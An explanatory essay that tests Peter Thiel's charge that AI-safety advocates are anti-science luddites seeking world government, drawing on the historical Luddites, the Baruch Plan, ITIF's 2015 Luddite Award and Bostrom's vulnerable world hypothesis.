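# The charge that AI-safety advocates are luddites who want world government, and how far it is true

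## The charge and the terms it uses

AI-safety advocates argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that research, policy or both should reduce the risk. Critics have called them luddites since 2015, and since 2023 Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has also accused them of wanting a world government. He made both accusations in one sentence during a series of off-the-record lectures on the Antichrist, which opened on 15 September 2025 according to SpaceDaily. He said that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "argue for world government to stop science". The quotation comes from recordings that the libertarian magazine Reason obtained and described in *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*.

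Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. He expects developers to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, before anyone knows how to control its goals. He thinks such a system would kill everyone, even without malice, because its goals would leave no room for people.

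Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the worry about AI to a wide readership. He argues that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Thunberg campaigns on the climate, so her aims are not evidence for or against a charge about AI-safety advocates.

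### What would show the charge to be true

Thiel's sentence contains three claims, and a person can hold any of them without the others.

The *anti-science claim* is that AI-safety advocates want scientific and technological progress in general to stop. Evidence for it would include advocates asking for a halt to medical or energy research as well as AI, or opposing AI out of a dislike of new knowledge as such, since that premise would condemn every other field too. Funding, doing or praising other kinds of research is evidence against it. A demand to stop one kind of AI is weak evidence either way, because people can want a ban on nerve gas without opposing chemistry. Critics make the serious objection that if AI comes to do much of the work of science, halting it would slow every other field. That may be a decisive objection to the policy, but it doesn't show that advocates want progress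 in general to stop.

The *world-state claim* is that AI-safety advocates want a single government with authority over all countries. It can be tested by looking at which subjects each proposal would let the new body make law on, and what powers the body would need to enforce that law. General jurisdiction would prove the claim. A mandate limited to AI would count against it, unless enforcement reached so far into ordinary life that the limit had no practical effect. Peter Thiel argues that enforcement would reach that far. In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, he said that to stop people from programming dangerous AI one would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and that this takes something powerful enough to control the whole world. His fear is an old liberal one, that nothing outside such a power could check it and nobody could move away from it.

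The *purpose claim* is that AI-safety advocates want a world government in order to halt science. It is false of anyone who does not want a world government. For those who do, it needs evidence of motive, which is harder to find than evidence of a proposal. An advocate might want a world government to prevent war or human extinction, and accept that this would limit some research. One useful test is whether the advocate would lift the controls if the danger disappeared, since someone who wanted them for safety would then have no reason to keep them.

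These tests apply to each person separately. A quotation from Bostrom is evidence of his views, but showing that the charge is true of AI-safety advocates as a group requires much more evidence.

### The Luddites of 1811–1816

On 11 March 1811 a group of stocking-knitters gathered outside Arnold, near Nottingham, and smashed 63 knitting frames with sledgehammers. *Outside the system* (Mitchinson, 2022) dates the movement from that night. Copycat attacks then spread across the north of England. The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly wrecked two frames in 1779 and who probably never existed. Klein recounts that employers received threatening letters from "Ned Ludd's office, Sherwood Forest".

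The knitters were skilled operators, and the frames they broke were the tools of their own trade. Their grievances had built up over decades. Parliament had repealed many of the laws that regulated wages and apprenticeships, and in 1799 it had banned trade unions. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, the Luddites wanted minimum wages, lower prices and an end to the flooding of their industry with unapprenticed workers. According to a page from Murray State University, the loss of foreign markets during the war with Napoleon made things worse, as did famine and high food prices, and the machines were merely the most accessible targets.

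Nearly every account repeats the phrase "collective bargaining by riot", which the historian Eric Hobsbawm used in *The machine breakers*. The paper distinguishes at least two types of machine-breaking. One type "implies no special hostility to machines as such"; workers who could not legally strike put pressure on an employer by attacking his property. Hobsbawm placed the Luddites of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire in this group. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* similarly concludes that protesters throughout the period from 1811 to 1830 tended to challenge the effects of machinery on labour rather than innovation itself.

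Efforts to rehabilitate the Luddites can go too far. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked shearing frames because the frames would replace them. They were hostile to that machine, even if they were not hostile to machines in general.

Parliament responded by making machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812. According to Project Syndicate (2014), the government sent more troops to the disturbed districts than Wellington then had against Napoleon in Spain and Portugal. More than a hundred Luddites were hanged or transported to Australia. By 1816, the economy was improving and the movement was declining, according to World History Encyclopedia.

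In lower case, "luddite" became an insult for anyone who seems to oppose technology. Maynard (2023), in *Afraid you'll lose your job to ChatGPT?*, notes that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were jointly nominated for a "Luddite Award" in December 2015 because they had voiced worries about AI. Other people use the name with pride. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990, and a group of New York teenagers who prefer flip phones and paperbacks call themselves the Luddite Club. The journalist Brian Merchant, in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), reclaims the original Luddites as the first rebels against big technology companies. He told National Geographic, in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, that the Luddites were protesting how factory owners used technology to erode wages and autonomy.

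The Nottingham knitters could have settled with their employers over pay, whereas Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever owned it and however fairly they shared the profits. He is therefore more hostile to that one machine than they were to theirs. Calling him a luddite is no evidence of his attitude to other technology.

### A ladder from voluntary standards to a world state

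"World government" causes more confusion than "luddite", because people use it for very different arrangements. In the Hoover interview, the host, Peter Robinson, read out a passage that gave "effective global governance" as the remedy, and he attributed it to Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. Thiel later restated Bostrom's position as "effective world government". Global governance covers any arrangement by which states settle shared problems, including a treaty on a single subject. World government, or a world state, means one authority that can make and enforce law for every country on all matters. The two are far enough apart that a scale is needed to describe the arrangements between them.

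| Rung | How it works | A case from atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Scientists or companies bind themselves, and nobody can compel them | American physicists hold back papers on fission from 1940 |
| National law | One state makes the rule and punishes violators within its reach | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Single-issue treaty | States promise one another to do, or not do, one thing, and each watches the others | The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 |
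| International inspectorate | A standing body checks whether states keep a promise on one subject | The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 |
| World state | One authority makes and enforces law everywhere, on everything | None has existed |

Most of the dispute over AI concerns proposals that fall between an international inspectorate and a world state. An international body might go beyond inspection and own the dangerous facilities, or punish a country without its consent. A "limited" world government would be more powerful still. In 1948 a contributor to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine described one as a United Nations able to enforce laws only on armaments and aggression. He contrasted it with a "full" world government, which would have powers over trade, tariffs and migration and a police force to enforce a general criminal code.

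Only the full kind is strictly a world state. But supporters of the limited kind also called it world government, so a critic who quotes them is using the supporters' own term.

### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

The world-state claim sounds plausible to many people because eminent scientists once did call for a world government, out of fear of a technology that scientists had made. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. An article in the *Atlantic Monthly* followed, which *Time* summarised. Einstein wanted the United States to give the secret of the bomb to a new world government, not to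 the United Nations or the Soviet Union, because he thought war was inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power".

Over the next two years Einstein filled in the details. In his open letter to the UN General Assembly, dated October 1947 and reprinted as *To the General Assembly of the United Nations*, he asked that the Assembly rank above the Security Council and that voters in each country elect its delegates by secret ballot, instead of governments appointing them. If the Soviet Union refused to join, the other nations should form a "partial world Government" covering at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas, and keep membership open (quoted in Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government (1945)*, 2017). No member could secede. In a 1947 article excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes*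 (2008), Einstein conceded that this carried a risk of civil war, but he still held that world government was "certain to come in time".

Other scientists made the case in *One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946), a paperback with a foreword by Niels Bohr and chapters by leading physicists. It sold more than 100,000 copies. Einstein's contribution called for a "supranational organization" that would make it impossible for any country to wage war. A nine-minute film of the same name, released later in 1946, showed pictures of Hiroshima and ended with a choice between uniting and facing destruction. Robinson played a clip of it to Thiel just before he read out the passage from Bostrom. Thiel fairly objects that the slogan presents two options as the only two, and that since nobody wants "none", listeners agree to "one world" before hearing what it would be like to live in.

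The world-state claim is therefore true of Einstein, but the purpose claim is false, since he wanted a world government to end war. The movement was not hostile to science either. The film opens with a tribute to centuries of shared discovery. According to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein*, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired, aimed to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy as well as to warn of the bomb.

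Governments considered something narrower than world government. In March 1946, consultants including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gave the US State Department a plan now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity with a military application. States could keep peaceful research and power stations. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no single state would inherit them all if the system collapsed.

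President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch hardened it. His speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the Authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Nations and their citizens could do other atomic research under licence, and the Authority would have a duty to promote beneficial uses. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

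Baruch's plan called for an authority much stronger than an inspectorate and much weaker than a world state. He said that he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem", but he also hoped to go further. He told the commission that a country giving up its winning weapon would want protection against other weapons too, and perhaps against war itself, and that a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. Anyone who suspects that single-issue control is the first step to something larger can cite Baruch himself.

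The plan had hard-headed supporters as well as idealistic ones. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress in January 1946 that America needed either an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy in them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that much of this support was shallow, and that by the middle of 1946 the United States was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to refuse, as Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the outset, while the Americans still held their bombs and could withdraw with little to lose. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months, with each country punishing violations under its own law and the veto left intact.

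On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its report on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* dispatch reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Without Soviet consent, the vote produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, had far weaker powers than Baruch had proposed. In *Arms Can Bring No Security*, Einstein (1950) still hoped for a "restricted world government", but he had become less enthusiastic about policing. He warned against expecting much from international control and recalled the failure of Prohibition.

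People who work on AI risk have studied this episode closely. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history of it at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, thanked Bostrom, and offered it as a source of lessons for governing AI, so Thiel can point to a real lineage. People within that lineage disagree about which lessons to draw. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and argues that any AI agreement should be designed to make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a more modest lesson, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology.

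## The 2015 Luddite Award

The scientists who warned about AI in 2015 asked for far less than Einstein or Baruch had, but critics still called them luddites. On 21 December that year, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award and invited the public to vote online.

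Two of the ten nominations concerned AI. One went to "alarmists" "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". ITIF named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as examples, and The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) also lists Bill Gates. The other went to people who wanted a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

The other eight nominations had nothing to do with AI risk. Vermont and other states had limited automatic licence-plate readers, and Ohio and others had banned red-light cameras. California's governor had vetoed radio tags in driving licences, Wyoming had in effect outlawed citizen science, and in ITIF's view the Federal Communications Commission had held back broadband. ITIF also nominated the paper industry for opposing electronic labelling, the Center for Food Safety for fighting genetically modified food,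 and "Europe, China, and others" for siding with taxi drivers against the customers of car-sharing services.

Most of these nominees had used law or lobbying against a particular product, whereas the AI alarmists had mainly talked. In its report on the nominees, ITIF argued that talk counted because modern luddites had exchanged the sledgehammer for something more powerful, "bad ideas". It said they use these ideas to persuade politicians and the public that innovation causes social problems instead of solving them.

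The alarmists came first in the month-long poll, with 27 per cent of the vote. Bolton (2016) reported the result on 19 January in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. The figure does not measure public opinion, because anybody could take part and ITIF's announcement does not give the number of votes.

### What ITIF meant by the word

Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and president, wanted faster AI development because he expected it to raise productivity and wages and create jobs. In ITIF's announcement of the winner, he said that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and was likely to erode support for research and adoption. In a passage that Gizmodo Australia quotes, he warned that a continued campaign against AI could "dry up funding for AI research", except for money to control it. He also thought fully autonomous systems were "more like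 a century than a decade" away.

In the same announcement he conceded that his two most famous winners were not luddites: "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called both men pioneers and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. He complained that they had demonised AI in the popular imagination and so given "aid and comfort" to a neo-luddite mood they did not share.

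In December ITIF had written that neo-luddites "want to foil technological progress" and seek a world largely free of risk and innovation, which is close to the full anti-science claim. By January it had retreated to a charge about the effect of Musk's and Hawking's words on other people. A luddite in this sense need not oppose any technology, or even be mistaken. For example, an engineer who correctly reports a crack in a bridge may still put people off bridges. To test this charge, one would check whether investors and politicians were frightened. ITIF did not accuse anyone of wanting a world government in either announcement.

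Atkinson's disagreement with safety researchers was also narrower than the award suggests. In the summer of 2015 he had chaired a panel that included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Nate Soares, the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute. According to ITIF's own summary, Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way, and InsideSources reported that he supported funding it. He objected to public talk of catastrophe, and FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some panellists of luddism during the discussion.

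In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) reduces Atkinson's advice to "Don't mention the risks" and plausibly answers that if no one were aware of the risks, no one would fund research on reducing them.

### What the accused had signed

Two open letters from 2015 state what many people alarmed about AI wanted done. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, hosted both.

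The first dates from January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The letter's text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories say that AI is progressing steadily and might even help to end disease and poverty. They recommend "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They ask for no pause, ban or new law, and expect other researchers to go on making AI more capable.

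Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking all signed. So did the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, the venture-capital firm that Thiel co-founded.

The signatories were so varied that the letter does not show how alarmed any one of them was. Both Hawking and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed it. Etzioni likened the fear of killer robots to weavers "throwing their shoes in the mechanical looms", which Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, reads as an accusation of luddism against Musk and Hawking. The letter is good evidence only of what the signatories were willing to ask for together, which in January 2015 was research.

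The signatories of the second letter did ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. Researchers presented the letter on 28 July at a conference in Buenos Aires, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines these weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition covers an armed quadcopter that searches for people who match a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets. The signatories argued that once one major power built such weapons, the others would follow, and that the weapons would soon reach terrorists and dictators because they need no scarce materials.

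The 2015 signatories modelled their request on the agreements that prohibit chemical and biological weapons, so they were asking for a single-issue treaty. States have not agreed to one. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling for negotiations to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute. The signatories also shared some of Atkinson's fear about public mood, as they worried that AI weapons would provoke a backlash against AI that "curtails its future societal benefits".

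Some journalists conflated the two requests. ITIF had listed the alarmists and the killer-robot campaigners separately, and only the alarmists won. Bolton treated the July letter as the main offence and wrongly told readers that it warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators. Blum also traced the "alarmist" nomination to the July letter in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*. A reader of either article could conclude that ITIF had singled Musk out for opposing robot weapons.

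### Turing, Wiener and Gates

The first replies came within days. Maynard (2015), in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, pointed out that Musk's company SpaceX had landed a rocket after launch on the day ITIF nominated him. On 24 December Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, noted that Alan Turing, the father of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, the father of control theory, had both written that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. Russell and Tegmark argued that if those two were luddites along with Gates and Musk, "then the word has lost its meaning".

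Russell repeated the argument in his 2019 book. He called it "an odd definition of 'Luddite'" that includes Turing, Wiener, Gates, Musk and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, because he ranked all five among the leading contributors to modern technology. He compared the accusation to calling nuclear engineers luddites for pointing out that a fission reaction needs control. He attributed the episode to tribalism among defenders of technological progress.

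ITIF had not named Turing or Wiener, but Russell and Tegmark implied that the luddite label would cover them too. That is fair if warning in public about superhuman AI is enough to earn the label. Turing wrote that even if people could keep such machines subservient by switching them off at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

The list is a good answer to what ITIF wrote in December, because it shows that people can warn about AI without being hostile to technology. It is a much weaker answer to what Atkinson said in January. He had already granted that Musk and Hawking were pioneers, and a pioneer can frighten investors as much as anyone else can. Turing's eminence also doesn't show that his unease was justified.

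Russell's better answer to the January version is that accidents harm a technology more than warnings do. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries abandoned nuclear power or announced plans to. By Russell's figures, the world has commissioned nuclear plants since 1990 at about a tenth of the pre-Chernobyl rate. On this view, an engineer who insists on better containment helps the industry. ITIF could reply that fear did part of the damage, since Germany hastened its exit after an accident in Japan, but it took a real accident to set off that fear.

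Russell also disputed Atkinson's reason for thinking the worry was premature. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. When to begin depends on both how long the solution will take and how far off the danger is. He and Tegmark added that ITIF had misrepresented Bostrom by bringing in self-awareness. Bostrom's argument does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

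ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a blog post from February 2016, attacked the premise that all innovation is good and asked whether supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were luddites too. It compared ITIF's prize with the Golden Fleece, which Senator William Proxmire awarded from 1975 to 1988 to shame wasteful spending, often on publicly funded research. Critics of the Golden Fleece had complained that public ridicule made researchers afraid to take risks, which makes it an awkward precedent for ITIF, an organisation that wants more risk-taking.

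Russell and Tegmark said that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research", and the January letter supports this. But for Russell, at least, that goal depended on how much time remained before superintelligence. At a workshop in 2018, he and others considered what they would do if they knew it would arrive within a decade. Russell said he would persuade developers to hold off building general-purpose agents, and would build a system that only answers questions. A critic could reasonably have predicted from this that advocates would go from asking for research to asking for restraint once superintelligence seemed close, as they did in the 2023 letter that called for a pause in training the largest models.

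### Did alarm starve AI of money?

Russell and Tegmark thought that events had already refuted Atkinson's forecast when he made it. AI was attracting more investment than ever in 2015. Musk had recently given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the Leverhulme foundation had followed with $15 million. In December Musk and others launched OpenAI with $1 billion in backing. According to Russell, by 2019 governments, companies and venture funds were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, and had invested more in five years than in the field's entire earlier history.

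Those sums now look small. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Not all of that pays for AI, but the field does not seem short of money.

Atkinson said only that alarm *could* dry up funding. Investors might have spent even more if Musk and Hawking had kept quiet, though nobody can know. But alarm also brought money in. According to Blum, Musk and his partners started OpenAI "ostensibly to keep artificial intelligence from being used to harm people", so worry about AI helped create one of its leading developers.

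Enthusiasm for AI faded in both earlier slumps because the machines were not good enough. The first boom ended when machine translation and early machine learning fell short of expectations, and the second when the "expert systems" of the 1980s proved inadequate for many of the tasks companies gave them. Russell's AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 by 2019. The cause of the slumps suggests that Atkinson was watching for the wrong threat to funding.

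The boom is not evidence for or against the warnings. Investors put money into AI because they expect it to be useful, and the people who gave the warnings expected that too. Russell points out that if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would be trying to build it, and so there would be no danger. The warnings are about what happens if developers succeed, so if the advocates are right, the boom has brought the danger closer.

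The failed forecast weakens the case for keeping quiet, since scientists raised the alarm in public and investment came anyway. But it should be little comfort to anyone worried about a legal limit on training AI models, because such a limit would cut investment directly, whatever the public mood.

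## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the fear of a surveillance state

ITIF mocked the AI alarmists in 2015 but did not accuse any of them of wanting a world government. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives critics, including Thiel, their best evidence for that accusation. Bostrom describes a necklace of cameras that everybody on Earth would wear and estimates its possible cost. He argues that the danger of future inventions is a reason to strengthen both policing and global governance, but declines to say whether the world should do so.

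AI plays a small part in the paper. Bostrom worries about invention in general and takes most of his examples from nuclear physics, biotechnology and the climate.

### The urn and the easy nuke

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks the total effect of the many balls drawn so far has been "overwhelmingly positive". Nobody has yet drawn a black one, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

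To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard, who went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to make one.

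Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because persuading his colleagues to stop publishing would have meant telling them why, which would have spread the idea. Even if the US government had believed him and closed every university physics department, the banned physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes, and executed people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anybody to assemble a bomb.

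In this story a government tries to stop a science, and Bostrom expects it to fail. Someone who wanted a world government in order to stop science would be unlikely to choose this example.

### What the hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if people keep developing technology, they will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition".

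Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" is a world order like the present one, with three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

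Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, by his estimate, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by 15 per cent or less. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. The lower threshold also makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, since more kinds of disaster count.

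Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What he thinks could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few willing people can cause it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to do something hugely destructive | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
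| 2b | A great many people gain from small harms that add up to disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance |
| 0 | Everybody proceeds in good faith and is unlucky | A physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | More caution by whoever goes first |

In a note, Bostrom lists the race to build superintelligence as a case where powerful actors have bad incentives. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Bostrom says it is unclear whether domestic surveillance would help with such problems, and that it might make them worse, because states that control their own people well have fought the bloodiest wars. Universal surveillance is therefore not his remedy for an AI race between a few large developers. It would become relevant if catastrophic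 AI were so easy to build that anyone could do it, which is the case Thiel has in mind when he talks about monitoring every keystroke.

### Why Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He finds the first two inadequate, and his reasons for rejecting the first bear directly on the anti-science claim.

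Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies, so stopping its development completely would require people everywhere to give up nearly all inventive activity. He calls this "hardly realistic" and adds that, even if it were possible, the permanent stagnation that followed would be "an existential catastrophe in its own right", which puts it in the same category as human extinction.

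He does favour restricting particular lines of research. His main example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make it easier to produce bomb material in secret. "What we would ideally want in this area", he writes, is "not technological progress but technological regress". He means that the world would be safer if uranium were harder to enrich, though a critic could make him sound opposed to technology in general by leaving out the words "in this area".

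Bostrom calls the general rule behind this example differential technological development. It holds that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the weapon or soon after it. He advises researchers not to work on bioweapons or on forms of climate engineering that would let one person alter the Earth's climate, and to think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. He wants more work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

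Some of his asides are less friendly to science. He doubts that amateur genetic engineering is worth the risk and suggests "glow-in-the-dark house plants" as an example of its benefits. In another note he describes the scientific ethos as pulling every ball from the urn as fast as possible and showing it to everyone. He is objecting to scientists' lack of caution about what they publish and wants most of their research to go on, though people who believe in open publication may find the description insulting.

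Bostrom expects differential development only to buy time. It does not solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage over defence for good.

Changing people's motives would help even less against easy weapons of mass destruction. Suppose nobody knows how many people it would take to devastate civilization with some new technology, and every order of magnitude from one person to a million is equally likely. Halving the number of people willing to do it lowers that number by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, out of six, so the chance of disaster falls by only about five percentage points. If the uncertainty covered three orders of magnitude, the chance would fall by about ten points. Bostrom's own estimate is a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

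### The High-tech Panopticon

That leaves policing and governance. If a weapon is easy enough to make, deterrence fails, because some people do not care what happens to them afterwards. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. States would have to stop them before they acted.

He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover all directions. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. Wearers may take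 the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and people check the officers for abuse.

Bostrom wrote in 2019 that a system for monitoring the entire world population might soon be feasible and affordable. He calculated that governments could run it for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

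Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" on purpose, to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used. The passage is hard to read as an endorsement, though he goes straight on to describe the system's benefits. He thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money even if nobody ever invented a black ball, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and cut the cost of police, courts and prisons.

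By Bostrom's own calculations, a government would have a reason to use the Panopticon against shoplifters, which is awkward for anyone who defends it as an emergency measure against mass murder. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that once a government has paid for surveillance, it can cheaply extend it to other offences. Countries disagree about what should be an offence, and a semi-authoritarian leader might use the system to stop peaceful protests.

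The Panopticon would also involve the kind of surveillance Thiel fears. Bostrom writes that the authorities could "directly observe everything that users type into their computers", so they would not need to break anyone's encryption.

Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear danger may be fatal. Such a surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain tomorrow how anybody can turn a laboratory's result into a weapon, with perhaps only hours or days of warning. One answer would be to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom himself calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that building it carries a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system can operate. He leaves open how well the safeguards would work,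 and says the protection might be worth some extra risk of totalitarianism.

### How much world government he has in mind

The passages on global governance are the strongest evidence for the world-government claim. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that could kill billions of people with a single malicious use. In that case, he writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to set up continuous surveillance of its citizens, or whatever else would prevent misuse. He says a country that refused because it valued personal freedom or had a constitutional right to privacy would be a delinquent member of the international community, like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He also says that people who value national sovereignty "may reasonably prefer to live under a world government" if the alternative is something like a nuclear holocaust.

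The global governance Bostrom describes would cover fewer subjects than these passages suggest. His hypothesis supports institutions that can prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate potential black-ball technologies and manage the worst environmental problems. Bostrom says they would not need the power to force cooperation on many other subjects. On the ladder from voluntary standards to a world state, such institutions stand well above Baruch's Atomic Development Authority, which would have covered a single technology, and close to the "limited" world government that some people advocated in the 1940s. When Thiel turns Bostrom's "effective global governance" into "effective world government", he exaggerates its range of subjects more than its power.

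Bostrom also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency. This is more alarming than a world federation in one respect, since nobody outside the superpower would have a vote. He offers it to show how little the hypothesis alone requires, and does not recommend it.

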